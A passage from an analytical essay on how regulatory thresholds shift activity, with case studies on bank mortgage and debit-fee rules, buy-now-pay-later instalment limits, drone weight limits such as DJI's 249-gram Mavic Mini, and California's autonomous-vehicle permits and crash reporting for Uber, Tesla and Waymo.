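US regulators now want banks to take back some of the mortgage business. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in February 2026 that banks' share of new mortgages fell from about 60 percent in 2008 to 35 percent in 2023, and their share of mortgage balances serviced fell from 95 percent to 45 percent, according to Orrick's *Fed's Bowman previews Basel revisions to bolster banks' mortgage activity* (2026). She blamed this partly on the 2013 rule about servicing rights. According to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's text of the speech, the 2008 figure was a bit high by historical standards because some large non-banks had just gone out of business.

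The Fed planned to stop making banks deduct large holdings of servicing rights from their capital, according to ICBA's *Bowman previews Fed proposals to support bank participation in mortgages* (2026). This would reverse the 2013 change but may not undo its effects. In *Basel III proposals could fuel further nonbank dominance*, Kingsley (2026) argues that the relief could make servicing rights easier for big non-banks to sell, which would strengthen those firms and make the banks' exit more permanent.

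Measuring the effect will also require a careful baseline. *Q2 data points to banks gaining mortgage share* (Nunes, 2026) reports that large banks' mortgage volume rose by 20.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The comment period on the proposals did not close until June, the last month of that quarter.

### The $10 billion line for debit cards

When someone pays by debit card, the shop's bank pays an interchange fee to the bank that issued the card. In 2010 Congress passed the Durbin Amendment, which told the Federal Reserve to limit these fees. The Federal Reserve's *Average Debit Card Interchange Fee by Payment Card Network* gives the cap as 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of the purchase, and one more cent if the issuing bank qualifies through fraud prevention. Banks with less than $10 billion in assets, counting their affiliates, are exempt. In 2024 the average fee was 51 cents on exempt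 transactions and 23 cents on covered ones.

At those averages, a bank with 100 million debit transactions a year would lose $28 million in annual revenue by growing past $10 billion in assets.

The exemption also gives other firms a reason to choose small banks. A technology firm that offers a debit card usually has no banking licence, so it needs a partner bank to issue the card. If the partner is exempt, the fee is higher and the two can share the difference. *Decoupled Debit*, by the payments consultancy Glenbrook, names Affirm and Cash App among the firms that benefit. S&P Global counted more than 50 US institutions that provide such services to technology firms, many of them with under $10 billion in assets. Zywicki (2026), a law professor and critic of the amendment, writes that these arrangements were "designed largely to avoid the $10 billion cliff."

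Technology firms had partner banks before the cap, though. *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, an Open Banker article by someone who joined the prepaid-card company Green Dot in 2006, says that Green Dot's partners then included Citibank and a unit of Synovus, one of the 30 largest US financial groups. But it also says that the extra fees exempt banks could earn, along with cheaper infrastructure and venture capital, helped to fund a later generation of no-fee accounts, and that the $10 billion line encouraged experiments at banks with "little infrastructure to manage it." So the exemption may have created some of the new card business as well as steering it towards small banks, but this account doesn't show how much would have grown anyway. Steering business to small banks may also increase harm, because a small bank may be worse at supervising a partner with millions of customers.

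The national figures suggest a moderate shift. Exempt banks handled 38.8 percent of debit transactions in 2023, 6.0 percentage points more than in 2011, according to the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*. Six points of the 100.7 billion transactions in 2023 is about 6 billion. The increase doesn't measure how much activity moved because of the cap, since the series starts in the year of the cap and can't show whether small banks were already gaining share. It could also understate the shift, because a bank that outgrows the exemption takes its cards to the covered side.

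The movement has recently stopped or reversed. Covered transactions grew slightly faster than exempt ones from 2021 to 2023. The exempt share of transactions, which also includes some prepaid and government cards from large banks, fell from about 41 percent in 2023 to 39.3 percent in 2024. The gap in fees was almost unchanged, so the firms that found it worthwhile to switch may already have done so. Fees also aren't the only attraction, since Fifth Third, a bank far above the limit, is expanding its partner business, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Rewrite Their BaaS Strategies Around Deposits and Fees*.

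Since 2025 the courts have put the cap itself in doubt. In August 2025 a federal judge ruled for Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that argued that the Fed had let banks charge too much. An appeals court agreed on 26 October 2026 and ordered the Fed to rewrite the rule, though the order is on hold while the Fed can still appeal (KFGO, *Appeals court upholds ruling in favor of North Dakota truck stop*, 2026). *Debit fee battle 'huge looming threat' to large retail banks* (Pizzolato, 2026) reported that a second challenge was due before another appeals court the same month. If the Fed lowers the cap and Congress leaves the exemption alone, the gap between what large and small banks can charge will widen, and so will the reward for using a small one.

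### Credit in four payments

The US Truth in Lending Act makes lenders disclose the cost of consumer credit. Its main duties apply to lenders that charge for credit or let customers repay in more than four instalments. Most "buy now, pay later" loans fall just outside these duties because they split a purchase into four interest-free payments over six weeks, and the lender earns its money from the shop.

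The Federal Reserve originally added the instalment count to stop sellers from escaping the Act by charging no interest and hiding the cost of credit in the price. It extended the rule to any credit repayable in more than four instalments, whether or not there was a visible charge. The Supreme Court upheld this in 1973, in a case about magazine subscriptions.

Five large lenders made 16.8 million of these loans in 2019 and 180 million in 2021, according to data ordered by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that now administers the Act. Online shopping also boomed in those years, so the growth can't simply be credited to the exemption. The four-payment format is also weak evidence of the exemption's influence, because Afterpay was already offering four fortnightly payments in Australia before it entered the US market in 2018. The exemption's threshold is national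 and decades old, so there are no less exposed counties to compare, and it is unknown how much lending moved because of it.

In 2024 the Bureau interpreted the law so that many of these lenders would have to handle refunds and disputes as credit-card companies do, but it withdrew the interpretation in May 2025. The same month New York passed a law to license such lenders. It defines the loans by their link to a particular purchase, so a lender can't escape the definition by changing the number of payments.

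### Why loans may move more easily than other things

The county comparisons are good evidence that rules on banks caused some lending to move. The estimate of how much moved in total depends on the model's assumptions, and the design does not measure whether the public ended up safer.

The results also come from a product that is unusually easy to move. A borrower with a standard mortgage gets the same money at nearly the same rate from a bank or a non-bank, and Fannie Mae will buy the loan from either, so switching costs and lost value in the moving condition are both close to zero. Shoppers also have no reason to notice which bank issued a debit card. A manufacturer may have to redesign a physical product to reach an exempt category and persuade customers to accept what the redesign removed, so the same compliance burden should move less activity. Jumbo loans are probably the better guide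 to such cases, because non-banks had the same regulatory advantage there and still could not supply the long-term money the loans required.

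## Drone weight limits and the aircraft built to fit them

Drone makers redesigned their aircraft to qualify for exemptions, which left customers with less flying time. In October 2019 the Chinese manufacturer DJI launched the Mavic Mini, a camera drone that weighed 249 grams in most of the world and 199 grams in Japan. American hobbyists had to register any drone over 250 grams, and most of Japan's drone rules applied from 200 grams.

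### Where 250 grams came from

US law requires owners to register their aircraft, but until 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not enforce this for hobby drones. In October of that year, as the number of drones grew, the FAA announced that hobbyists would have to register too, and it asked a task force which drones were light enough to exempt. The task force had 25 members, including DJI, Amazon, Walmart and an airline pilots' union, and met for three days.

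Their reasoning, set out in the FAA Registration Task Force's *Task Force Recommendations Final Report* (2015), concerned a drone falling on someone's head. From a British defence study they took the estimate that an impact of 80 joules has a 30 percent chance of being fatal, and they looked for the weight that hits that hard. A falling drone speeds up until air resistance balances its weight, and then falls at a constant speed, its terminal velocity V:

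m × g = ½ × ρ × S × C × V²

Here m is the drone's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of air, S is the area the drone presents to the air, and C is its drag coefficient, which is lower for a more streamlined shape. The energy at impact is ½ × m × V², so substituting for V² gives

energy = m² × g / (ρ × S × C)

A drone measuring 10 by 20 centimetres, with a drag coefficient of 0.3, has 80 joules of kinetic energy at terminal velocity if it weighs about 245 grams. The task force put the weight at 250 grams, with the drone falling at 25 metres per second.

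It then estimated how often such a drone would kill someone, assuming one crash per 100 flight hours over a city with 10,000 people per square mile, a fifth of them outdoors. The estimate was less than one death per 20 million flight hours, about a thousandth of the actual rate in general aviation, which covers private and other non-airline flying.

Weight has little effect on this estimate because it mainly changes the 30 percent chance that a hit is fatal. Even if every hit were fatal, a drone of the same size would kill only about once in 6 million hours. Stockwell and Schulman (2016), in *Defining a Lowest-Risk UAS Category*, similarly argued that risk depends mostly on the pilot's skill and the number of people below, and that the limit should be around 2 kilograms. They worked for DJI, which stood to gain from a higher limit, but some task force members also thought 250 grams was low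 enough to cover toys. Others wanted no exemption at all.

The estimate left out collisions with aircraft because the task force had no data on them. The members all agreed that the FAA should not reuse the number for operating rules unless safety concerns required it. Within a year, regulators abroad were using the number. Stockwell and Schulman list proposals in the EU, Canada and Russia, and blame them on a misreading of the task force's report. The task force had worked out the number for one kind of harm and one legal duty, but it became the threshold for many other rules, including, in some countries, whether a drone may fly over people.

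### One gram under the line

Japan set its own weight limit in 2015. Pilots needed a permit to fly at night, near buildings, over crowds or beyond their own sight, but drones under 200 grams were exempt from most of these rules. The reasoning, according to DroneXL's *Japan wants stricter rules for mini-drones* (2020), was that such light drones would mainly fly indoors.

DJI got under that limit by fitting a smaller battery. The South China Morning Post's *Why is the lightest Mavic Mini only available in Japan?* reports that the two versions were the same size, but the Japanese one flew for 18 minutes on a charge and the other for 30. A DJI representative confirmed to the paper that the company made the lighter model to fit the regulations. Japanese buyers gave up 12 minutes, or 40 percent of their flying time, to avoid the paperwork, and those minutes are the lost value, v, in the moving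 condition from the theory section.

This is unusually clear evidence of redesign, because the company was selling the same aircraft at the same time with the bigger battery in countries with a 250-gram limit.

Why DJI made the 249-gram version is a little harder to establish. DJI's public explanation was safety, and a consumer electronics company might have built a small drone anyway. The Drone Girl's *249 gram Mavic Mini* (2019) asks why DJI also made a 199-gram model if 249 grams was safe enough. DJI has since listed five models under 250 grams and said of the regulators' limit, "we took that as a challenge." According to Stockwell and Schulman, no aircraft rule anywhere seems to have used 250 grams before the task force chose it, so DJI is unlikely to have arrived at 249 by chance.

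In June 2022 Japan lowered its weight threshold to 100 grams, and another company redesigned its drone to fit. Zero Zero Robotics cut the weight of its palm-sized flying camera, the HOVERAir X1, from 125 grams to 99 for the Japanese market, according to the trade site DRONE.jp's *ZeroZero、重量99gの超軽量カメラドローン「HOVERAir X1 Smart」を日本で発売* (2024). Ito and Sallee found the same pattern in Japanese cars, where the spikes in the distribution of weights moved when the government moved the thresholds.

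Specifications like these can prove that a company redesigned a product and, together with a statement from the company, can prove why. They can't show how many flights moved to the exempt side, because three kinds of buyer can own the same 249-gram drone. The first would otherwise have flown a heavier drone, so their flights moved. The second wanted the smallest drone in the shop, so theirs did not. The third took up flying only because there was no paperwork, so their flights are new.

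DroneXL calls the Japanese Mavic Mini a great sales success, but sales figures would not separate these buyers. The best available count of people flying drones below a weight limit has the same problem. It is an estimate by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) that a new limit would affect up to 500,000 people who fly drones between 100 and 250 grams. Counting the models bunched at 249 grams would not be enough either, since a best-seller and a flop would each count as one model. A good estimate would need flight hours by weight, from before and after a limit changed.

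### Hobbyists and everyone else

The United States also had an exemption that depended on the user. A 2012 law barred the FAA from making new rules about model aircraft flown purely for recreation, as long as flyers met certain conditions, such as following a flying organisation's safety guidelines. The same law confirmed that hobby drones were aircraft. So in 2015 the FAA argued that requiring hobbyists to register was not a new rule, because the law already required aircraft to be registered.

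A hobbyist sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the registration requirement for recreational flyers. Congress restored it that December in its annual defence bill. In 2018 Congress replaced the 2012 protection with a narrower exemption. Recreational flyers stay outside the commercial pilot rules only if they meet certain conditions, including a safety test and limits on where and how high they fly.

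The registration exemption depends on both the drone's weight and its use. Commercial flyers must register a drone of any weight, so a 249-gram drone is exempt only when flown recreationally. An estate agent who photographs houses with a Mavic Mini has to register it, but a neighbour who flies the same model for fun does not.

The user line relies on self-classification, because the pilot decides whether a flight is recreational. A photographer can cross it by describing a paid flight as practice, which takes almost no effort and doesn't require a smaller battery. An inspector can check a drone's weight with a kitchen scale, but checking a flight's purpose means finding out what happened to the pictures.

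The usual incident counts are a poor way to tell whether the hobby exemption covers the riskier flyers. The CAA's *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2023) gives 18,290 police reports of drone flights that raised a legal, nuisance, criminal or safety concern between November 2020 and October 2023. Police recorded 5,005 of these from January to early October 2023, up 10 percent on the same period a year earlier. These totals combine drones of every weight and pilots of every kind, and flying may have grown by more than 10 percent.

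Better counts would require knowing who was flying. Japan's transport ministry says it introduced registration because the authorities could not identify the owners of drones that caused problems (MLIT's *Handbook for Unmanned Aircraft Registration* (2022)).

### Regulators lower the line

Japan's government announced its plan for a 100-gram drone weight threshold in late 2020, about a year after the 199-gram Mavic Mini went on sale. DroneXL names that model among the capable light drones that prompted the change. The ministry said the reason was that some drones under 200 grams could now fly stably outdoors. Since 20 June 2022, owners have had to register drones weighing 100 grams or more.

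Britain followed on 1 January 2026. Until then, people flying drones under 250 grams did not have to take the CAA's free online theory test. The CAA's *Review of UK Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Regulations* (2025) said that the 250-gram limit may once have been appropriate, but that many highly capable drones now weighed less. About 70 percent of those who gave a view opposed extending the test to lighter drones, although model aircraft flyers, who were especially opposed, sent in more than three quarters of all online responses to the consultation.

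The CAA also used the 100-gram threshold to remove an exemption for "toy" drones. Whether a drone was a toy could depend on whether its packaging would attract children, and the regulator found that this confused users and enforcement bodies. From 2028, camera drones of 100 grams or more are due to carry Remote ID, which broadcasts the aircraft's identity and position. Owners of older drones without it would have to attach a module. To close another way around the weight limits, the CAA proposed to count the module's weight, so two extra grams would take a 249-gram drone over the 250-gram limit.

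The EU already requires owners of most camera drones under 250 grams to register, though they generally don't need training, according to DroneXL (2026). After drone sightings shut several airports in late 2025, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Drone and Counter Drone Security* (2026) promised registration and identification for all drones above 100 grams. The EU's aviation safety agency then drafted rules that would also require training above 100 grams and prevent a drone with Remote ID from taking off until its owner enters a valid registration number. The first changes could take effect in mid-2028.

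| Who has to register | Under 100 g | 100 to 249 g | 250 g and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Commercial flyers | Commercial flyers | Everyone |
| EU | Owners of most camera drones | Owners of most camera drones | Everyone |
| UK | Nobody | Owners of camera drones | Everyone |
| Japan | Nobody | Everyone | Everyone |

The British theory test applies to drones weighing 100 grams or more, with or without a camera. In the United States, the 2018 law requires recreational flyers to pass a test whatever the drone weighs, so an American hobbyist with a light drone now avoids registration but still has to take the test.

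DroneXL objects that registration does nothing about the people behind the airport scares, because hostile operators will never register, and that a lower weight threshold mostly builds a database of law-abiding hobbyists. This is probably right about deliberate intruders but less convincing about careless ones. In a survey for the CAA, only 21 percent of drone users could name the 400-foot height limit without prompting, and a compulsory test reaches the users who don't know it. Registration also lets the police set aside the flyers they can identify and concentrate on the rest.

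### Which harms the weight limit reached

Moving to lighter drones reduced the harm that the task force calculated. In its formula, impact energy rises with the square of the mass, because a heavier drone of the same size also falls faster. The Japanese Mavic Mini is 20 percent lighter than the standard one, so it would hit the ground with 36 percent less energy. Registering a heavier drone does not soften its fall, though it may make the owner more careful. In the net-harm formula, lighter drones are a case where the exempt channel is safer.

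DJI's claim that people who fly a Mini "instead of a heavier drone" are flying more safely is therefore sound, but it applies only to people who would otherwise have flown a heavier drone. The Drone Girl expected the Mavic Mini to bring in people whom the cost and the rules had kept out. Their flights add a small new risk, which could offset part of the safety gain.

The gain was also small to begin with. Stockwell and Schulman reported that by late 2016 popular types of small drones had killed no one in tens of millions of flight hours.

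Making drones lighter does little to protect privacy. A 249-gram drone can film a neighbour's garden as well as a heavier one, and a pilot who switches to the lighter drone may no longer appear in the register that would have helped the neighbour complain. The EU dealt with this by tying a registration duty to the camera, so a manufacturer can't avoid it by making the drone lighter.

A drone's weight probably affects how much damage it does if it hits an aircraft, and some task force members pointed out that small and medium birds very rarely cause fatal crashes. But much of the cost of drones near airports comes from closing runways, and controllers who stop flights after a sighting are unlikely to know what the drone weighs. The closure of London's Gatwick airport in 2018 cost airlines more than £35 million, according to figures the CAA collected.

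The move to lighter drones probably helped people under the flight path a little and made pilots harder to trace, because the weight limit addressed only the harm from falling drones. The regulators' reasons for lowering the limit fit this reading. Japan cited stable outdoor flight, Britain cited the capabilities of light drones and the European Commission cited security. None based the change on light drones having become more dangerous when they fall.

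Lowering the weight limit addresses those other harms only indirectly, and it works only as long as very light drones perform poorly. The 99-gram HOVERAir can fly no higher than 15 metres and sends live video only 30 metres, which limits the trouble it can cause near an airport, though these limits may be due as much to its purpose as a selfie camera as to its weight. The 200-gram exemption rested on a similar assumption that light drones would perform poorly, which held until manufacturers had a reason to build a better drone under that weight.

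## Vehicle permits and crash reports

Inspectors have no instrument that measures a car's level of automation the way a scale measures a drone's weight, because the levels describe how a person and a machine divide the work of driving. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. At Level 3, the system drives under certain conditions, and a person takes over when prompted. A Level 4 car needs no human help within its limits, such as a mapped city, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

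### Why the duties start at Level 3

California law defines an autonomous vehicle as one whose technology can drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it. The definition excludes driver aids such as lane keeping and adaptive cruise control, unless together they can drive the car without monitoring. The reasoning is that up to Level 2, a licensed human is responsible for everything the car does, and the state already licenses human drivers, requires them to have insurance and fines them for violations. From Level 3 upward, nobody may be watching the road, so the state needs another way to check that the car drives competently.

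The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which autonomous cars may use the roads, and the CPUC decides which of them may carry passengers. A company needs the DMV's permit first, and if the DMV suspends that permit, the company automatically loses its CPUC authorisation too.

| | Level 2 car with a driver | Autonomous car (Level 3 and above) |
|---|---|---|
| DMV autonomous-vehicle permit | Not needed | Needed |
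| CPUC permission for paid rides | Charter-carrier permit | Charter-carrier permit and a place in an autonomous-vehicle programme |
| Quarterly reports to the CPUC on trips and incidents | Not needed | Needed |

Companies in the CPUC's "drivered" programmes, which cover autonomous cars with a person at the wheel, also file reports. To a pedestrian, a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver looks just like a Level 2 car with an ordinary driver. Which duties apply depends on what the software could do if the driver stopped paying attention, and the company that wrote the software knows most about that.

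### Uber in San Francisco and Tempe

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in Volvos fitted with its self-driving system, with an employee behind the wheel of each car. Uber had not applied for a DMV permit, and the DMV told the company to stop the same day. Anthony Levandowski, who ran Uber's self-driving work, replied that the law covered cars that could drive without someone controlling or monitoring them, and that Uber's cars could not. He also pointed out that the DMV did not require a permit for Tesla's Autopilot.

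A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars, so Uber could not legally drive them on California's roads at all. The next day Uber loaded them onto a lorry for Arizona, where the governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly welcomed the company. By February 2017 Uber was carrying passengers in Tempe. On the night of 18 March 2018 one of its test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road there. The employee at the wheel had been streaming a television programme on a phone.

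The DMV's decision almost certainly caused those 16 cars to move, since they left a day after it and Uber had wanted to stay. But the decision may not have caused all of Uber's later driving in Arizona. Uber was already testing in Pittsburgh and expanding, and Arizona had courted self-driving companies since 2015, so Uber might well have gone there anyway.

California's permit cost $150, and 20 companies held one when Uber refused to apply. Uber later applied, and by March 2017 it had a permit to test two cars in San Francisco. When Herzberg died, the company could have tested in either state and was doing most of its driving in Arizona. Arizona's lighter rules may have been part of the reason, but so may its dry weather and wide roads.

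It is harder to show that the move caused the death. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major US accidents, found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing among the contributing factors. But California's rules would have allowed much the same test. They required a trained driver, insurance and reports, but not a second employee in the car, and Uber had dropped that role a few months before the crash.

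The states differed most clearly in what the public could find out. California made companies report each year how often test drivers had to take over from the system. Waymo reported about one takeover for every 5,600 miles in 2017. In Arizona, Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per takeover, according to company documents that the New York Times obtained after the crash. The two companies may not have counted takeovers in the same way, but a gap this large would have prompted questions if Uber had had to publish its figure. We can only guess whether those questions would have come in time to change how Uber tested.

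Uber's case is good evidence that activity moved (m in the net-harm formula) but weak evidence that moving made it riskier (r_u), because one death is too few to estimate a rate.

### Tesla's paid rides

The DMV accepted from Tesla the same argument that had failed for Uber. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, Tesla's lawyers classed Full Self-Driving, its most advanced driver-assistance package, as Level 2, and said they expected the feature for city streets to stay at Level 2 when Tesla released it to all its customers. In January 2022 the DMV told a state senator that it was reconsidering its position because of software updates and videos of dangerous use, but it did not go on to require a permit.

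Tesla has held a California permit to test autonomous cars with a driver, but it reported only 562 miles under that permit between 2016 and 2019, and none in the next few years. Over the same period, its customers drove enormous distances with its Level 2 systems, which the permit rule doesn't cover, and Tesla collected data from their cars. Tesla had begun selling Autopilot in 2015, before it had any ride service to protect. The permit rule is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Tesla develops its software in customers' cars, though it did make that method less burdensome than testing under a permit.

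The ride service is a less clear case. It began in July 2025 under a charter-carrier permit, the kind that limousine firms hold. Tesla (2025) told the CPUC that the service had given more than 40,000 rides by the end of October, and that nearly all of them used Full Self-Driving at some point.

In a later filing, Tesla described the service it had started in Austin in June 2025 as autonomous. So in consecutive months Tesla opened a service it called autonomous in Texas, where it needed no state permit at the time, and a supervised one in California, where an autonomous service would have needed several. This resembles DJI's two versions of the Mavic Mini, but it is weaker evidence that the rules caused the difference. Tesla may have wanted a driver in San Francisco for other reasons, such as steeper streets and denser traffic, or it may not have thought its software was ready.

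If the rules did push Tesla towards using drivers, the result could be safer than what they prevented. An attentive driver can catch the software's mistakes and help when the system meets something new. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in traffic lanes and junctions because they requested more help than remote staff could give. Tesla told the CPUC that its cars finished every ride that day. But Herzberg's death shows what can happen when the person supervising a car stops watching, and it is hard to know how often Tesla's drivers stop watching without the kind of records that the autonomous programmes collect.

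### Waymo's request and Tesla's answer

In August 2025 the CPUC opened rulemaking 25-08-013 on autonomous passenger services. The *Order Instituting Rulemaking* included a section on Level 2 systems, with questions about whether carriers should train their drivers, inform passengers or buy more insurance.

Waymo asked the CPUC to make ride services that use Level 2 cars file the same quarterly reports as companies in the drivered deployment programme. According to Tesla's November reply (Tesla, 2025), these reports cover the time and place of each trip; the miles driven; the vehicle's identity, environmental impact and wheelchair access; the date, place and type of each collision; and any traffic citation. In January, Waymo (2026) also asked that Level 2 services be required to get each rider's consent before a trip and to stop calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi".

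Waymo gains if a competitor has to carry the same paperwork, so its request isn't disinterested. That doesn't make it wrong.

Tesla supported training for Level 2 drivers and advance notice to riders, and said it already provided both. It said drivers should respect a passenger's request at the start of a ride for the car to be driven manually, but it objected to mandatory consent, partly because a Level 2 driver is supposed to decide when to switch the system on.

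Tesla's main argument against the reports was that supervised cars differ from autonomous ones. Waymo itself had written that a human driver must be ready to take control of a Level 2 car at all times. Tesla argued that treating the two alike would confuse consumers and give the CPUC a lot of data of little value. It also argued that the request exceeded the CPUC's authority over autonomous vehicles.

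This is a plausible reading of the law. If the legislature has said that a Level 2 car is not autonomous, the autonomous-vehicle rules are an odd place to regulate it. But the CPUC also licenses charter carriers, whatever they drive, and Tesla acknowledged that the agency could ask any of them for data on particular trips or incidents. So the dispute is more about whether the CPUC should collect this information routinely than about whether it may collect it at all.

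Tesla also warned that the reports might discourage carriers from using Level 2 systems, which it believes save lives. This is the moving condition applied to safety equipment. If reporting applied only to cars with the system, a carrier could avoid it by buying cars without one, and a rule meant to reduce risk might increase it. Whether that would happen depends on how burdensome the reports are. A taxi firm that uses lane keeping on the motorway might well switch it off to avoid filing quarterly reports. Tesla would be unlikely to do the same, because its whole service is built around Full Self-Driving. A duty that applied only when the system does most of the driving would largely avoid this problem, but the CPUC would have to define "most".

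In October Tesla had similarly argued that limits on Level 2 use could send investment to other states. In November it said it knew of no other state that applied its autonomous-vehicle reporting rules to Level 2 cars. Uber's move to Arizona suggests that companies may indeed relocate when a state takes their cars off the road. A reporting duty is much milder, and Waymo, which files the reports, has built a large service in California.

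### Whether the label fits

The definition in California law depends on a system's capability, but the SAE standard, the source of the levels, assigns a level according to what the developer designed the finished feature to do. Under that standard, a Level 4 feature should not be classed as Level 2 merely because a test driver is supervising it. On that reading, Uber was wrong in 2016, because it was openly testing a system that it meant to run without a driver.

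Tesla has a better case than Uber had. Full Self-Driving is a finished product that Tesla sells to the public on the condition that they supervise it, as the drivers in its ride service do. But Tesla has long said that it intends its cars to drive themselves, and it already runs a service in Austin that it calls autonomous. The claim that the San Francisco software can't drive without monitoring fits if that software differs a lot from Austin's, but is harder to defend if the two are nearly the same. An outsider would need to compare the software to settle this, and under self-classification Tesla doesn't have to allow that.

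In 2024 Tesla unveiled the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. In September 2026 New York officials said that Cybercabs operating under supervision did not need an autonomous-vehicle permit. A company can therefore design a car for driverless use and still keep it outside the permit system by having a person supervise it. The officials' position applies only to New York's permit, and the Cybercab also faces a federal inquiry.

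In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of overstating its cars' autonomy to buyers, because the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" implied that the cars could drive themselves when they could not. In December 2025 the agency adopted a judge's finding that the marketing had been deceptive, and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state for 30 days unless the company corrected the marketing. In February 2026 the DMV said that Tesla had made the correction.

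This ruling supports Tesla's classification, because the DMV's case depended on the cars not being autonomous, though people sometimes cite it as a sign that Tesla is dodging the autonomous-vehicle rules. The DMV objected to Tesla describing the cars one way to customers and another way to the permit office. According to Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025), Tesla was meanwhile using the name "Robotaxi" for a California service with a driver in the front seat.

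In its filings, Tesla argued that new rules about names would be redundant because state law already bans misleading advertising and the DMV can enforce it. The ruling shows that the DMV can enforce the law, but the case took more than three years from accusation to decision. In 2016, Uber told California that its supervised cars were not autonomous. By 2025, it was asking the CPUC to protect passengers from companies that described supervised cars as autonomous.

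### What the CPUC decided

The CPUC's draft decision of September 2026 dealt with permits, airports and new types of autonomous vehicle. It did not address Level 2 cars, and it left the proceeding open. Under the draft, a company in the driverless pilot programme could carry passengers at airports for the first time. Driverless and drivered services would both have to publish where, when and in what weather they operate. Tesla had opposed this kind of disclosure, arguing that the information included trade secrets.

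In early December the commissioners voted 5–0 to allow the airport rides, according to Hale (2026), in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports*. They also dropped the draft's requirement that the CPUC approve those rides, though an airport must still agree. Only companies with autonomous-vehicle permits can use the new rule, so it slightly increases the benefit of being covered by the permit rules.

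Holding a permit also makes a company easier to restrict. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo's cars from state freeways in November 2026 after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard". The DMV could act quickly because Waymo's right to drive depends on a permit that sets out where its cars may go. Tesla's service has no such permit for the DMV to narrow. If Tesla's cars caused similar concern, the state would have to act against the drivers or the company's other licences, or ask the federal government for a recall.

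### Crash reports from both sides of the line

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. This federal rule, the Standing General Order, covers both Level 2 systems and Levels 3 to 5. Tesla told the CPUC that anyone who wanted information about serious Level 2 crashes could look in these reports, so it matters how much people can learn from them.

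NHTSA published the first counts in June 2022, covering about ten months of crashes. Companies had reported 392 crashes with Level 2 systems, of which 273 involved Teslas and 90 involved Hondas. They had also reported 130 crashes with higher-level systems, 62 of which involved Waymo. These counts alone do not show that Tesla's system was three times as dangerous as Honda's, or that Waymo's cars were the most dangerous of the autonomous ones.

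Adjusting for the number of cars makes the first comparison look even worse for Tesla. Tesla then had about 830,000 cars with these systems on US roads and Honda about six million, so Tesla had roughly 330 reported crashes per million cars and Honda 15, a ratio of 22 to 1. But Tesla owners may have used their system for many more miles. Tesla's cars also send crash data back to the company automatically, whereas Honda relied largely on customers to report crashes, so Tesla probably learned of and reported a larger share of its crashes. A fair comparison needs the miles driven on similar roads with the systems on, which the order doesn't require companies to supply.

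Crash comparisons can vary widely, as Tesla's ride service shows. Tesla said it had reported only three events involving its charter cars in the first 40,000 rides. In one, a passenger opened a door into a cyclist's path, and in the other two, another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind. If the average ride was 5 miles long, which is a guess, the cars drove 200,000 miles with passengers, or about 67,000 miles per event. Tesla's filing compares its technology with a national average of one crash every 702,000 miles. On this assumption, the ride service's event rate would be about ten times the national crash rate.

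That would be an unfair conclusion, because three events are too few for a reliable rate, Tesla does not appear to have been at fault in two of them, and the national figure draws on a survey of crashes serious enough for a car to be towed. But the comparison Tesla prefers is also unfair. Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot technology, about nine times better than the national figure. Drivers use these systems heavily on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, and Tesla's cars are newer than the average American car. Neither calculation shows whether supervised Teslas are safer than other cars doing the same trips.

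In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the order. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash instead of one. A Level 2 crash no longer has to be reported just because a vehicle was towed, although a crash at the higher levels still does. Minor crashes at the higher levels now have to be reported only if they cause more than $1,000 of damage. These changes lower the number of reported crashes without making any car safer, so counts from before and after June 2025 aren't comparable. They also widened the reporting gap between Level 2 and the higher levels, because a crash in which a vehicle is towed but no one is injured must be reported for a Waymo but not for a supervised Tesla.

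The reports also differ in detail. In its 2025 reports on the Austin service, Tesla withheld the written accounts of the crashes as confidential business information, while Waymo's were public.

This weakens Tesla's argument that the federal reports make Waymo's proposal unnecessary. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven, while the CPUC's quarterly reports would include both. Researchers could then compare the crash rates of Tesla's supervised rides and Waymo's driverless ones in the same city. Waymo told the US Senate about a similar comparison, in which the insurer Swiss Re analysed Waymo's first 25 million driverless miles and found a better record than that of human drivers, including those with driver-assistance systems. That study accounted for miles driven, but Waymo took part in it, so an independent one would be more persuasive. The Congressional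 Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) lists changes to the reporting requirements among Congress's options.

### Heavy trucks: a ban that ended

California's ban on heavy autonomous vehicles is a better test of whether regulation makes companies relocate than Uber's case, because it covered a whole industry for years and then ended in April 2026.

During California's ban, driverless trucking developed in other states. TuSimple, based in San Diego, ran a truck with nobody on board in Arizona in 2021. Kodiak, based in Mountain View, did much of its testing and its first driverless deliveries in Texas. Aurora, based in Pittsburgh, began regular driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025. The two Californian companies are the clearest evidence of this shift, because they kept their engineers in California but ran their driverless trucks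 in other states.

Dozens of companies tested autonomous cars in California over the same years, so the state's engineers, investors and permit system were evidently no obstacle to testing there. Waymo tested cars around San Francisco while running its truck programme from a hub in Dallas, until it shelved trucks in 2023. It was probably responding to the law, since testing autonomous trucks was illegal in California but testing cars was allowed.

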